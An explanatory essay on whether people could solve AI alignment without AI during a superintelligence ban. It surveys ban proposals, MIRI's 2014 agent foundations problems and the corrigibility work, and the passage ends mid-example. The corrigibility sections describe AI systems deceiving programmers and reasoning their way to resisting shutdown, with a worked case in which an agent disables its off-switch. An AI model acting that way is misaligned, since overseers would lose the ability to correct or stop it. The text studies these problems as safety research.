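# Could human researchers solve AI alignment within decades without help from AI?

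## What people working without AI would have to deliver before a ban is lifted

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The problem exists because nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. Developers set up a neural network, a mathematical structure that holds billions or trillions of numbers called weights, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network scores well on some task. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls the weights "grown" or "found", and adds that people understand them little better than they understand thoughts by looking inside a brain. Developers therefore can't give the finished system a particular goal by writing it into a line of code.

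Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People can switch off or retrain a weak system that turns out to have the wrong goals, but they may not be able to do this with a system that outthinks them. Several groups therefore want governments to prohibit superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment. Each proposal needs a lifting condition, which is what must be true before the ban ends. Whether people could meet that condition within a few decades without help from AI depends a good deal on what it is, and the existing proposals differ on this more than their supporters usually mention.

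### Why the bans reach AI that improves AI

Building AI is cognitive work, so an AI system that is good enough at it can help build its successor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that a system makes itself meaningfully more capable and the improved version then makes further improvements, so the gains compound. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965. The institute says it is now emerging, as systems at the leading companies automate parts of their own development. Aguirre expects a runaway in capability once AI systems pass the critical threshold of doing AI research as competently as human researchers.

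The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, spent most of its history studying the mathematics of how a highly capable AI could be safe. It now argues for an international halt, and its governance researchers have drafted a treaty for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives two reasons for stopping before AI can automate AI research. The first is that such automation might produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years, which leaves little time for alignment. The second is that it could make the ban harder to enforce. The ban works mainly by capping the computation used for training, and a system that discovers more efficient algorithms could make up for the cap. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models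 do as well as watch for the training of new ones, which is much more invasive.

Salib (2026) doubts that the self-improvement loop will happen, arguing in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a system able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable system, including its own successor, for much the same reasons people do. Such an AI would face its own alignment problem. Because the argument concerns what an AI would choose, it has less force where a company decides to have its models work on the next model, which is closer to the automation that the Institute for Security and Technology describes. If Salib is right, the loop is a less urgent concern, but alignment is still as hard as it was.

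### What "without AI" can mean

A ban like this may or may not also exclude AI from alignment research. "Human-only research" here means research in which people supply the ideas, proofs and experiments, and it can be defined more or less strictly.

The strictest grade, AI-free research, excludes trained models entirely, so experiments on neural networks would stop. Researchers could still use paper and ordinary software, and much of the mathematical work on ideal reasoners and decision-makers could continue almost unchanged.

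In object-only research, people may study AI models but not consult them. A researcher may train a small network, provoke it into misbehaving, or do interpretability, which means trying to work out from a network's internal numbers what it computes and why. The researcher writes the code, reads the results and comes up with the ideas without help from AI.

Frozen-tool research also allows people to use AI models that existed when the ban began as assistants. Those models can write experimental code, search the literature or check a proof, but they are never improved. How much help this grade allows depends on the date of the freeze. A ban that began in 2020 would have left researchers with almost no help from their tools, while one that began today would leave them with systems that already carry out parts of AI development. If the freeze came late enough, "human-only" would no longer be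 an accurate description of the research.

### The Statement on Superintelligence: an agreed opinion

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets the shortest condition for lifting a ban. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released the statement in October 2025, and it had 71,390 signatories by July 2026. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once the plan has strong public buy-in and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, which disciplines count, or what proportion of their members would have to agree.

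Researchers cannot produce a consensus directly, but they can produce work that leads to one, and the wording narrows down what that work would be. "It will be done safely" is a prediction about an actual project and its staff, so a theorem about idealised agents would not be enough by itself. Scientists would need something to agree about, most plausibly a safety argument: a reasoned case, based on evidence about a particular system and the people running it, that the system will not cause a catastrophe. "Controllably" also rules out a superintelligence that treats people well but that nobody can stop. The builders would apparently need corrigibility, meaning that the system accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to prevent them.

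The signatories do not all set the same standard. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch announcement, quotes several of them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, wants scientists to determine how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse. Read literally, that is close to asking for a theorem that covers even malicious users. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the Statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which sounds more like licensing a reactor or a drug. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control.

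Fry's remark matters more because Aguirre, the institute's executive director, also holds that superhuman general-purpose AI of the type companies now pursue would be inherently uncontrollable. If so, no research could satisfy the word "controllably" for that type of system, and the condition amounts to a permanent ban on it. Aguirre does leave room for more powerful systems, presumably of some other design, once people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely. Before starting work, researchers trying to meet the Statement's condition would want to know whether it is one they could meet or a permanent ban.

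Public buy-in is largely outside researchers' control, but for many people it seems to depend on the scientific condition being met. In a poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

None of this requires human-only research. The Statement covers only the development of superintelligence, so alignment researchers could keep using AI models, including ones newer and better than today's. It is therefore less strict than even the frozen-tool grade. The difficulty would come with the most capable models, because an AI good enough to solve alignment might be hard to distinguish from the prohibited superintelligence.

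### MIRI's draft agreement: a track record and trusted methods

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it can go ahead safely, "potentially decades" from now. The draft articles contain no scientific test for ending the halt. In the long version of the proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and Article XIV lets an Executive Council amend it by consensus, with a review conference every three years. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so legally the halt ends when those two governments agree to end it.

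In the main text, Scher and colleagues leave the details open but say the conditions for lifting a ban "may include" an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems, and an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. Governments might also insist on answers to unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability.

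This gives researchers a more definite task than the Statement does. They would need methods, and a record of success that gives outsiders grounds to trust the people who vouch for those methods. The record has to consist of solved problems, so somebody must decide which problems count and how to tell when one is solved. It must also span years, and neither adding researchers nor finding a brilliant solution in the first month would shorten that wait. The monitored project would presumably need its own safety argument at each step. The consensus about methods for superintelligence has to form before they can be tested on one, so it must rest on theory and on evidence from weaker systems.

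Scher and colleagues base "decades" on uncertainty rather than on a forecast of research progress. They argue that because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, states should prepare for a long halt. Leaders could end it early if they came to think a shorter one was enough. The accompanying timetable, which the draft presents as hypothetical, has a stage in which the world directs its capacity to alignment and the related social problems, followed by one in which it builds superintelligence using the solutions. Neither stage has dates. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), part of the purpose is to allow time for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds".

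Article VIII restricts only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It permits and encourages applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Companies may keep running existing services, including existing versions of ChatGPT, on chips that inspectors monitor. A technical body can also approve some modest new training runs, including specialised ones for narrow safety purposes. So the draft seems to let researchers use AI tools that already exist and study some small new models.

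However, the encouraged applications do not explicitly include alignment research. A Research Controls division would decide which work states must monitor and which they must prohibit, and an alignment technique that also made general-purpose models much more capable would probably be prohibited. The permission for existing models rests on the drafters' judgement that, as of August 2025, running existing AIs did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by much. They warned that monitoring would get harder, perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities grew before an agreement took effect. Under a later agreement, states might have to restrict the tools that alignment researchers would most like to keep.

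### *A Narrow Path*: a way of measuring

ControlAI, a campaign organisation founded by Andrea Miotti, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. In the plan's Safety phase, countries adopt laws meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The Stability phase adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo the laws. In the last phase, Flourishing, people build a "science and metrology of intelligence" and safe-by-design engineering as foundations for transformative AI under human control.

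The barrier is supposed to hold for 20 years if governments build it properly. That figure is not an expiry date or an estimate of how long the science will take, and the last phase has no deadline. The stated goal of that phase is AI that transforms society and that people still control, which is more modest than superintelligence.

An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear before it is built, because people have units for force, instruments that measure it, and laws that connect a design to its strength. AI developers have no equivalent, so they train a system and then test it to find out what it can do. Miotti discusses this gap, and what a mature science of intelligence would look like, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Scher and colleagues also concede that the field has no reliable way to predict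 when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and that nobody knows what scale of training would produce them. Because they lack the measurement they would prefer, they use a cap on computation as a substitute.

To meet this condition, researchers would have to deliver a quantity worth measuring, a procedure for measuring it, and a law that predicts it from a system's design. Of the conditions for lifting a ban discussed here, this is the one an outsider could check most easily, because the law's predictions can be tested. But it covers only half the problem, since someone could know exactly how capable a system will be without knowing what it will try to do. Safe-by-design engineering would have to address the other half, and its requirement looks much like MIRI's demand for methods that work.

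*A Narrow Path* restricts the use of AI more than the other plans do. It rules out AIs that improve AIs, AIs able to break out of their environment, and AIs without known bounds on what they can do, and it limits how generally intelligent any system may become. In a reply to readers, its defenders explained that the rule against AIs improving AIs covers "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, such as neural networks, and does not cover code that people write. A frozen model that checks a proof about agents would seem to be allowed. A frozen model that devises a better way of training other models to be honest is a found system improving found systems, and the rule has no obvious exception for improvements in safety. The plan thus seems to allow frozen tools for theory and measurement, but comes closer to object-only research for work that changes the models themselves.

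### The circularity

Suppose a ban forbids any AI capable of doing alignment research and ends only when researchers have solved alignment. If humans can't solve it without such an AI, the ban can never end under its own terms, and anyone who wrote or supported it as a delay would be mistaken about its effect.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of its premises. One option is to loosen the ban and allow AI into the research, as the Statement does by default and MIRI's draft does for existing models. Another is to let governments end the ban by agreement whether or not the science is finished, which Article XIV makes possible. That removes the circularity, but also most of the ban's protection. Some people would accept a permanent ban. Aguirre comes close to this for the kind of AI now under development, since he thinks that tools lacking at least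 one of full autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence could deliver most of the benefits. The remaining option is to deny that only AI could do the work, a factual claim that can be partly assessed from the record of human research.

People often confuse the strong form of that premise, that humans could never solve alignment unaided, with the weak form, that they would merely take much longer. Scher and colleagues report that OpenAI once had a team, Superalignment, whose aim was to automate alignment research, and that the Alignment Science team at Anthropic now treats this as a priority. Those choices are evidence for the weak form at most, because a company in a race would want to automate the work even if people could finish it in thirty years. If only the weak form is true, people could still solve alignment during a ban, provided the ban could last long enough.

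The plan to have AI do the research has a similar problem in reverse. Scher and colleagues object that early AGIs may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that AGIs capable enough to do so would carry more risk. To rely on their work, people would need the systems to be aligned already, or at least contained well enough that misaligned ones still did useful work. The plan may therefore require a fair amount of alignment before it can produce any, although there could be a range in which a system is strong enough to help and too weak to do great harm. Researchers at MIRI doubt that people should rely much on finding that range. If a frozen model happened to fall within it, a ban could keep the model there.

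## The agent foundations problem list of 2014 and what became of it

A fair way to judge how fast people have progressed is to check what happened to problems researchers wrote down years ago. Alignment is a young field and has few lists old enough for this. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced one on 23 December, along with six supporting papers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states each open problem in a few sentences, so later results can be compared with the original statements.

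Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an agent that is part of its world would ideally reason, choose and pursue goals. It uses logic, probability theory and decision theory, so almost all of it counts as AI-free research.

The largest part of the agenda is about how to design an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all. It contains four problems: how an agent should model a world that it is part of, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. The rest of the agenda covers corrigibility and ways for a system to learn what its operators value.

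### Why Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems

Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to machines. The last criterion had its own section in an earlier version, titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They argue that people cannot safely ask an AI to design error-tolerant AI if the first AI has incentives to deceive its programmers. They also think people need to understand a task before they delegate it. Someone who had never heard of probability theory would struggle even to describe the task of "finding good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", let alone check the result.

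Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their model for this kind of work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of every possible continuation and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers know from Shannon's description what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to describe a similar ideal solution for general intelligence.

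Soares and Fallenstein want people to understand both exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why a particular practical system will solve it. They say that the second kind of understanding has to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. Solving everything on the list would therefore not be enough to lift a ban on building such systems, since somebody would still have to connect the theory to a machine that the ban forbids.

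A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong announcement, doubted that even the first half could come early. He thought that safety and capability must develop together, and he had found even a primitive working prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. If he is right, a ban that allows experiments on existing models would hinder alignment research much less than one that allows only work on paper.

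This research agenda is also in tension with the limits on research in MIRI's draft treaty. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress on their topics might make it easier to design intelligent systems in general. They expected it to help much more with designing aligned systems, but a treaty inspector would have to rely on their judgment about that.

### World-models for an agent inside the world

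Soares and Fallenstein start from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A predictor receives bits from its environment one at a time and is scored on how well it predicts the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the bits, and it gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run the full procedure, but the theory defines good prediction exactly.

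The definition assumes that the predictor sits outside the environment and exchanges only bits with it. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is predicting, and events in that world can overheat, copy or rewrite that hardware. Soares and Fallenstein call the missing theory naturalized induction. It would have to specify which possible worlds contain the agent, how to weight those worlds by simplicity, and how to score the agent's performance.

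A companion problem, ontology identification, is how to connect a goal to the AI's model of the world. Suppose developers want an AI to produce diamond, which they define as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the AI's best model of the world is quantum-mechanical, it may contain nothing labelled "carbon atom", so the AI needs a rule for identifying diamond in that model. Rewarding the AI whenever its sensors report diamond does not solve this, because a capable agent could collect the reward by taking control of the sensors.

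The best-known formal advance on world-models addresses only one piece of this. Solomonoff's predictor is not a computer program, so its hypotheses can't include a world that contains another predictor like itself. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano defined a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the device. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output a 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs a 1 half the time, and the definition allows either answer when the probability is exactly one half.

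In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to define learning agents that can consider worlds containing other agents as powerful as they are. Game theory had also lacked a good way to do this. But these agents still exchange signals with their environment from outside it, and nothing in the environment can damage or edit their thinking process. Naturalized induction in the 2014 sense and ontology identification are both still open problems.

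### Decision theory for a program that can be copied

A deterministic program that faces a choice will take exactly one action. To choose well, it has to work out what would happen if it took each of the others, which requires a definition of "would happen" for actions the program never takes.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A program that plays against an exact copy of itself and uses ordinary causal reasoning will treat the copy's move as fixed, since neither program can physically affect the other, and will defect. But the copy runs the same code, so either both cooperate or both defect. A better theory would have to account for this logical connection. It would also need a criterion for what counts as a copy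 when the other program is written in a different programming language or matches the first only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein call the missing piece a theory of logical counterfactuals.

Wei Dai had proposed one promising idea, updateless decision theory, in 2009, five years before the list. Under this theory, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning which situation it was in. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the theory with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that has just seen heads loses $10 by paying and gains nothing, so under the standard theories it should refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying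 is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10) and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays.

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares published functional decision theory, which belongs to the same family. An agent following this theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that the function will produce the same output everywhere else it runs. Such an agent cooperates in the game against a copy. But applying the theory requires knowing which parts of the world depend on the function and what would be true if the function had an output that it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general method for this. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes,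 since people can interpret the same process as computing different functions. Functional decision theory gave philosophers a clearer position to argue about, but there has been little progress on the problem of logical counterfactuals since 2014.

### The Löbian obstacle

An AI system that designs a better AI system needs some basis for trusting what it builds. The designer can't check every action in advance, because a successor whose actions it could fully predict would be no smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning under this limit Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. The explanatory page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but their knowledge of how it searched through possible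 games justified their belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent could reach such a belief by mathematical proof, and described an obstacle. Suppose agent A reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers). A takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on agent B, which is faster and cleverer but uses the same system and follows the same rule.

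Write □P for "there is a proof of P in T". Because A knows B's rule, it can establish that:

*if B takes action b, then □(b is safe).*

Before it switches B on, however, A needs to establish that:

*if B takes action b, then b is safe.*

To get from one to the other, A needs the step "□(b is safe) → b is safe" for every action b that B might choose. The step means only that A can rely on proofs in T, which it already does, but A has to prove the step within T. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system like T can prove "□P → P" only when it can prove P itself.

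The proof assumes that T proves □P → P. It then uses a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct a self-referential sentence L, which T proves is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then P", because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together with step 1, this means that T proves P. So □L → □P.
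3. By assumption □P → P, so □L → P.
4. This is exactly what L states. T can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L, and step 3 then gives P.

For A to approve B in general, T would have to prove "□(b is safe) → b is safe" for every action b open to B, including poisoning a city's water supply. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that poisoning the water supply is safe. So if T proves only true statements about safety, A cannot give B general approval. A could instead look for a separate safety proof for each of B's possible actions, but then A would have to do B's reasoning in advance.

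One way around this is to give the successor a weaker system. If A uses T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true, then A can trust a successor that uses only T. But that successor must give its own successor a still weaker system, and the chain ends after a fixed number of generations. People who imagine an AI improving itself usually expect each version to be stronger than the last. By the time of the agenda, MIRI's researchers had partial solutions in toy models but no general solution.

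Löb's theorem can also be useful. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and five colleagues studied programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. They both cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, which is a statement of the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. An opponent that defects can't exploit either program.

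Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters. Soares and Fallenstein concede that it might look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical agents will have to reason with uncertainty, but they reply that many of the same difficulties reappeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although Demski and colleagues note that he did not show that an agent reasoning this way would trust itself. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later post about this line of research, asked whether one could simply assume a "fixed meta level", so that the AI could become very powerful without ever rewriting the part of itself that governs how it learns. People might be content with such a system during a ban, since they would not be relying on runaway self-improvement.

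### Logical induction

Probability theory, the obvious replacement for proof, also has a gap, in that it assumes reasoners already know every logical consequence of what they believe, and no real reasoner does. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Someone who hasn't calculated that digit might reasonably give it a one in ten chance of being a 7, but the laws of probability don't permit this. They require that whenever one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that is a logical truth, so it follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2.

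Garrabrant and colleagues replace the perfect reasoner with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are its prices, so a probability of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Every day, a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast. By the usual mathematical standard, that means in polynomial time, so the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

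A trader exploits the market if its potential losses are limited but its potential gains are not. To check this, one values the trader's shares in every way consistent with the theorems published so far. A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, which requires that no such trader can exploit the market.

The digits of pi show how the criterion constrains prices. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents for digits that nobody has calculated yet. A trader sells one share on each of a thousand such digits and collects $150. About one digit in ten turns out to be a 7, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $50. By waiting for earlier bets to settle and staking only a small part of its money, the trader can limit its losses and repeat the trade forever. If the price were 6 cents, a trader could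 buy a thousand shares for $60 and collect about $100. Only a price of 10 cents denies both traders a steady profit, so a logical inductor's price for late, uncalculated digits must approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process reaches a digit, its share price moves to $1 or $0.

This example assumes that no fast method can predict late digits of pi, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the market would have to adjust its prices to match.

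Garrabrant and colleagues prove their main theorem, that a computable logical inductor exists, by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm merges a list of all possible traders into a single supertrader, which takes more of them into account each day. It then finds prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading. Since no trader on the list can make unlimited money at those prices, the criterion holds.

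Garrabrant and colleagues had collected 17 features that writers since at least I. J. Good in 1950 had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, that it be computable and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proved that ten more follow from these. For example, a logical inductor learns, long before it can run a program, that the program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input. It also comes to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, without the paradoxes that made agent A fail.

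This is striking because Soares and Fallenstein had written less than two years earlier that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable or possible in such a reasoner. One of the 17 items requires a reasoner to become certain of a general claim as it sees more and more confirming cases. No computable method can do this while also becoming logically consistent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does not meet this requirement.

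Nobody can use the algorithm in practice, because every day it has to simulate a longer list of traders and search by brute force for prices at which their combined orders cancel out. Its guarantees also mostly concern what happens eventually. The price for late digits of pi approaches 10 cents, but the theorem gives no useful bound on how many days this takes, and until then a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. It also has no way to concentrate on questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result a partial solution, "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Shannon's complete game tree was also impractical, but programmers soon found shortcuts that approximated it, whereas researchers have yet to build a practical reasoner out of logical induction.

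### Trust again, in 2025

Logical induction suggested a new way to approach the problem of trusting a successor, which Demski and colleagues took up in March 2025. They say that an agent's properties "tile", like identical tiles repeated across a floor, if the agent has no motive to change them over time. Their work covers humans as well as machines, so it includes the question of when people can justifiably rely on an AI's decisions.

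As far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had yet published a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, 16 years after Dai proposed the theory. Their first theorem assumes that the agent chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation, and that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes the agent rewriting itself then has an equivalent that behaves the same way without the rewriting, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the rewrite. They find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything at the start, so it never has to rely on a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

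Demski and colleagues' best theorem shows, under five assumptions, that an agent that decides one situation at a time has no reason to rewrite itself. One assumption rules out cases where the agent fails to coordinate with itself. In their example of such a failure, an agent has to press a green or a red button on two occasions without remembering the first. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it suspects that its other self will press red, it presses red too and gets only $5. Another assumption is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. A third is that the agent judges the value of its best future choice accurately, or at least does not underestimate it, before it knows what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it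 is.

An undated set of follow-up notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-move assumption by allowing the agent's estimate to be slightly wrong. The error enters the final result once and does not compound. The notes don't show that a learning agent's error would shrink to zero, which the agent would need in order to trust itself fully.

Demski and colleagues had hoped to avoid such assumptions with logical induction, but they explain why it falls short. An updateless agent acts on its starting beliefs, and a logical inductor's starting beliefs are close to arbitrary. The agent would also need to assign a probability to every complete state of belief it might reach, but a description of such a state is much longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability by then. They sketch several repairs, some based on unpublished work by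 Sam Eisenstat, and conjecture that these would lead to better theorems, "if still woefully unrealistic" ones. They say tiling theorems are still far from being much practical use.

### The list rewritten, and a new theory of time

In 2018, MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant restated the whole agenda in "Embedded Agency", an illustrated series for a general technical audience. The series traced the problems to a single fact, that an agent is part of the world, smaller than the world, and made of the same kind of material. Decision theory and world-models remained as headings. Trust in a successor became part of "robust delegation", together with corrigibility and learning what people value. Logical uncertainty no longer had its own heading. A fourth heading, "subsystem alignment", covered the danger that parts of an agent might pursue goals that conflict with those of the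 whole, which had no entry of its own in 2014. "Embedded Agency" made the field much easier for newcomers to understand, but it solved none of the problems and left researchers with more to do than they had listed in 2014.

Garrabrant's next major result was the theory of finite factored sets, which he published in 2021. It is a method for inferring which of two variables comes first in time from statistical data alone. Suppose two bits, X and Y, are recorded many thousands of times, and whether they differ is independent of X but not of Y. This would happen if X were 1 in 70% of cases and Y were a copy of X with an error one time in ten. With the usual causal diagrams, one can't determine from data on X and Y alone whether X influences Y or the reverse. Garrabrant's theory also treats "whether they differ" as a variable. Since X and this variable are independent and together determine Y,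 the theory places X before Y, provided the independence is not a coincidence.

This matters for agent foundations because an agent inside the world has to choose its own variables, and will often describe the same thing at several levels of detail. Garrabrant proved the theory's central theorem, which links the structure of a finite factored set to the independences in data. The theory doesn't cover what would happen if a program did something it logically can't do, so it leaves the 2014 question about decisions open.

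### The tally

The judgements below follow what the researchers themselves have written. Those on decision theory and trust come from Demski and colleagues in March 2025, and results from the year and a half since could change them.

| Problem | Date posed | Best result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling a world that contains the agent (naturalized induction) | 2013, in the 2014 agenda | Reflective oracles, 2015–16 | Open; solved only for worlds that contain equally powerful agents |
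| Finding the objects of a goal in a new world-model (ontology identification) | 2011, in the 2014 agenda | No general result from this programme | Open |
| What would happen if a program chose differently (logical counterfactuals) | 2014 agenda | Updateless decision theory, 2009; functional decision theory, 2017 | Open |
| Probabilities for unproved mathematical claims (logical uncertainty) | 1950 or earlier, in the 2014 agenda | Logical induction, 2016 | Largely solved in principle; unusable in practice |
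| Trusting a smarter successor (Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle) | 2013, in the 2014 agenda | Tiling theorems for updateless agents, 2025 | Partly solved, under strong assumptions |

By this count, people working without AI largely solved one of the five problems in almost twelve years and made some headway on another. The count drops to zero if a solution must be an algorithm that a computer could run, because logical uncertainty would then still be open. Logical induction appeared only 21 months after the agenda, but 66 years after Good described the problem.

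The list is also one institute's choice. Soares and Fallenstein picked problems partly because they looked tractable, so the ones they left out may be harder. But a researcher who works on neural networks might argue that we can align a real system without a theory of naturalized induction, just as engineers built good bridges before anyone understood the atomic structure of steel. If so, we can learn little from the open rows in the table about when a ban could end.

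The difficulty of the problems is also hard to separate from the lack of people working on them. Five people wrote *Logical Induction* and three wrote *Understanding Trust*. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would spend about half its time on a new agenda about machine learning, a few weeks before it published the old agenda's best result. A dozen years of work by so few people is weak evidence of what a few hundred could do in thirty years. But the record does suggest that some of the work has to be done in sequence, which limits how much more people could speed it up. For example, Demski and colleagues could identify what logical induction lacks for an updateless agent only because somebody had already invented logical induction.

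## Agents that accept shutdown, one problem followed from 2015 to 2026

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that does useful work, lets people switch it off, and has no reason to interfere with the switch. It is one part of corrigibility, which was also on the 2014 agenda, and it has a clearer record of progress than the five problems in the table. Researchers stated it precisely at the start, and people at several institutions have worked on it since.

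MIRI released the first paper on the subject, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), in October 2014, ahead of a workshop the following January. It lists four requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

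Most agents would resist shutdown by default. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if it cares nothing for its own survival. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent without this motive. They rejected the idea of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, because it would still have the motive and would now also have a reason to look for methods that the programmers' definition of "deception" missed.

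To make the problem manageable, they studied a toy case with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal goal for the agent, which may be flawed, and a shutdown goal, which rewards it for stopping safely. They have to combine the two so that:

1. the agent shuts down when someone presses the button;
2. it does not try to prevent the press;
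3. it does not press the button itself or get someone else to;
4. any agents it builds also obey the button;
5. otherwise, it pursues the normal goal.

### Utility indifference

Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. The programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3, and disabling the button lowers the agent's payoff by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

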